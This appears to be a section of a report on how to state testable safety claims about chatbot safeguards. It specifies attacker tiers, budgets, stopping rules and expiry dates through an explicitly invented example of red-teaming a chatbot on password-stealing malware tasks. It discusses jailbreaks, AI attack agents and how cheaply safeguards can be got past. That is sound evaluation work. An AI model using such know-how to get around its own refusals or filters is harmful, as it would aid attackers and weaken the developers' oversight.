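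To understand the success criterion, readers need to know who judges the result and what feedback the attacker gets. Clymer and colleagues consider telling red-team members the correct answer in advance. Red-team members who know the answer have an easier task than a novice, because they can see which part of the model's answer is wrong and keep working on it.

Few test reports mention a stopping rule, but without one a developer can get a clean result by luck. Suppose an attack works on 2% of independent tries. A batch of 50 tries has a 36% chance of producing no successes. A developer who runs three batches and reports only the best one has a 74% chance of reporting zero successes.

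### From "the model resists misuse" to a testable claim

Suppose a company says its chatbot "resists misuse". Without a threat model, nobody could disprove this. The company might replace the sentence with the following specification, in which all the details and results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | A program that steals saved passwords; 100 versions of the task |
| What the attacker knows | The company's public description of its refusal training and output filter |
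| What stays secret | The weights of the model and the filter, and the filter's scores, all held on the company's servers |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts, with text in and text out; no fine-tuning |
| Side information | Anything on the public web, including old malware |
| Skill | Novices can program but have never written malware; experts have broken another chatbot's safeguards |
| Budget | Different for each tier; every account suspension uses up one hour |
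| Success criterion | The program works on an isolated test computer |
| Stopping rule | Attackers leave a task when they succeed or the budget runs out; the company reports every run |
| Date | Tested 2–20 November 2026; expires on 20 February 2027 |

The rule about suspensions comes from Clymer and colleagues. In the procedure they describe, a separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The developer adds that time to the attackers' total instead of banning the red team, which would waste the testers' time.

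Each tier can also use the methods of the tiers listed above it. The company tests the tiers in order and counts a task as completed for a tier if that tier or an earlier one completed it.

| Attacker | Budget | Tasks completed | Conclusion | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies published jailbreaks | 30 prompts per task | 0 of 100 | These prompts don't work on these tasks | A change to the model or filter |
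| Novice who has read the description | Two hours per task | 4 of 100 | Novices without special tools rarely succeed in two hours | A published method that novices can follow, or a leak of the filter |
| Novice with an AI attack agent | The same, plus 500 tries and $20 per task | 19 of 100 | This agent makes novices much more successful | A better agent, or weaker limits on accounts |
| Five experts with the agent | 40 hours each in total | 63 of 100 | The safeguards don't stop a small expert team for a week | A patch, once a retest confirms that it works |
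| Someone with the weights | None | Not tested | None | Not applicable |

The first row supports only a limited claim. Even if the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. The test also uses a fixed list of prompts, so if someone posts a new jailbreak online, the result could stop reflecting what such attackers can do.

The company needs some comparisons to interpret the other rows. Suppose novices complete 3 tasks with only a search engine, and 71 with a version of the chatbot without safeguards. The 4 tasks in the second row then look like a good result, because the protected chatbot gave novices almost no extra help. The company also needs to test the attack agent without the chatbot, because the agent runs on another AI model that might be able to write some of the programs by itself. If the agent completes 5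 tasks alone, the chatbot made a difference to about 14 of the 19.

New attacks can invalidate the second row but not the fourth, because the fourth reports a result from five experts who completed 63 tasks, and that result remains valid until somebody changes the system.

The company can now make a more informative claim: "In November 2026, novices with a paid account completed 4 of 100 password-stealing tasks in two hours each, compared with 3 without our chatbot. With a $20 attack agent they completed 19, and five experts completed 63. We did not test attackers who have the weights."

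Stating the attacker in the claim itself is safer than putting it in a list of limitations. Thaker and colleagues found that WMDP's creators had warned against relying on their unlearning benchmark alone, because this could give a false sense of safety. Several later papers still relied on it alone.

### Who should play the attacker

The developer knows the system best and can test it before release. But designers often attack their own defences badly, as the studies of image classifiers showed, and a company's staff may not want to delay a launch. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend hiring contractors who own no shares in the company and paying them a bonus for getting past the safeguards. The developer they describe also replaces contractors who do much worse than the rest.

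Outside experts can still test safeguards poorly if they get too little information. Clymer and colleagues want them to have at least as much access as a real attacker, including any description of the safeguards the company plans to publish after launch. They should also be able to buy jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them.

An open competition brings in people with ideas the developer would never have had. The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge let teams propose extra data and models, then published a list of about 50 permitted resources before the results were due, which made the attackers' resources unusually clear. Teams could not compete officially against an anonymiser they had built unless they had released its code. But a competition has no fixed budget per person, and the best of several hundred entrants may be far more skilled than the attacker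 in the claim.

AI agents are the cheapest attackers to rerun. Evaluators can rerun the same agent after an update to test whether the defence has changed, or run a newer agent against the same defence to test whether attackers have improved. A report should therefore name the agent's version and settings. Human contestants still beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, so an agent's failure is weak evidence that a skilled person would also fail.

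It is probably best for the developer to run the early tests and for outsiders to run the ones that support the claim. Agents can then repeat the tests after every update, and a bounty can stay open for attacks that nobody anticipated.

### AI assistance and the age of a result

A tier defined by skill is only stable if novices can't easily obtain an expert's abilities, and in computer hacking they increasingly can. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the ability to work across every stage of a cyberattack was no longer limited to the most technically sophisticated attackers, as it traditionally had been. It also expects AI agents to make an attacker's level of risk harder to judge from the techniques they ask a model for.

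CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes how AI affects the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously found thousands of such flaws. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, has built its own AI system to test their defences.

This evidence is about attacks on software, which require different skills from getting past a chatbot's refusals. But AISI's automated method of producing universal jailbreaks suggests that the same thing is happening with jailbreaks. Once novices can run such tools, the label "novice" no longer describes how good the attack will be.

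A simple model shows how this limits the life of a result. Suppose an attack now costs C and its cost halves every h months. An attacker with budget B can afford it after

$$t=h\log_2\frac{C}{B}$$

In the invented example, five experts worked 200 hours in total, which costs $40,000 at $200 an hour. That cost would have to halve a little more than four times before someone with $2,000 could afford the attack. This would take about 26 months if the cost halves every six months, or 13 months if it halves every three. A company that knew the rate could use it to choose a retest date.

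The effort an attack takes may not decline smoothly, because an expert who publishes the method may cut it to almost nothing overnight. A claim therefore needs both an expiry date and a list of events that trigger a retest. AISI gives new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways around safeguards as examples of outside developments that can change what users get from a model. Common Criteria has a similar rule for products built from already evaluated parts. Evaluators normally needn't re-examine vulnerabilities that were public when the parts were evaluated, unless something such as a new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

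Clymer and colleagues also simulate how risk changes after a universal jailbreak appears. The risk rises above the acceptable limit after three months, so a developer who responds within one month is fast enough. The three-month figure depends on example numbers and on an attacker who needs weeks of help. If someone could do the damage in a few days, a response within a month would be too slow.

### Cost, precision and convenient choices

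Testing every tier is expensive, mostly because of the experts. In the invented example, the experts cost $40,000, while 200 hours of novices' time at $30 an hour costs $6,000 and the agent costs $2,000. A small developer could run the first three tiers and write "not tested" beside the others. This is less reassuring than a full test, but much more useful than a vague claim.

A detailed specification can also look more exact than it is. The boundary between a novice and an expert is partly a matter of judgement, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed more about the most capable attackers than about the others. Testers can reduce the problem by reporting hours, dollars and numbers of successes separately rather than as one score. The figures would still be rough, but readers could see what they were based on.

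Publishing a successful attack may help others repeat it. Readers of a safety claim usually need to know who succeeded and with what resources, but not the exact prompt. The developer can give the prompt to an outside reviewer and publish the rest. GlobalPlatform, the industry body where O'Donoghue chairs the group on attacks, requires members of that group to sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy makes the result harder to check, so the reviewer has to be independent of the developer.

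A developer may also choose whichever attacker the safeguard withstands. In the example, the company could publish only the second row and truthfully report that novices completed 4% of the tasks. Setting the tiers before the test helps, but a company could still set them too low. Developers should therefore adopt the Common Criteria rule on residual vulnerabilities and report any successful attack they know of, even from an attacker outside the claim. Guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence agency, only requires evaluators to report vulnerabilities one level above the level tested. That seems too lenient for an AI safeguard, because within months a tool can let novices carry out an attack that once required an expert.
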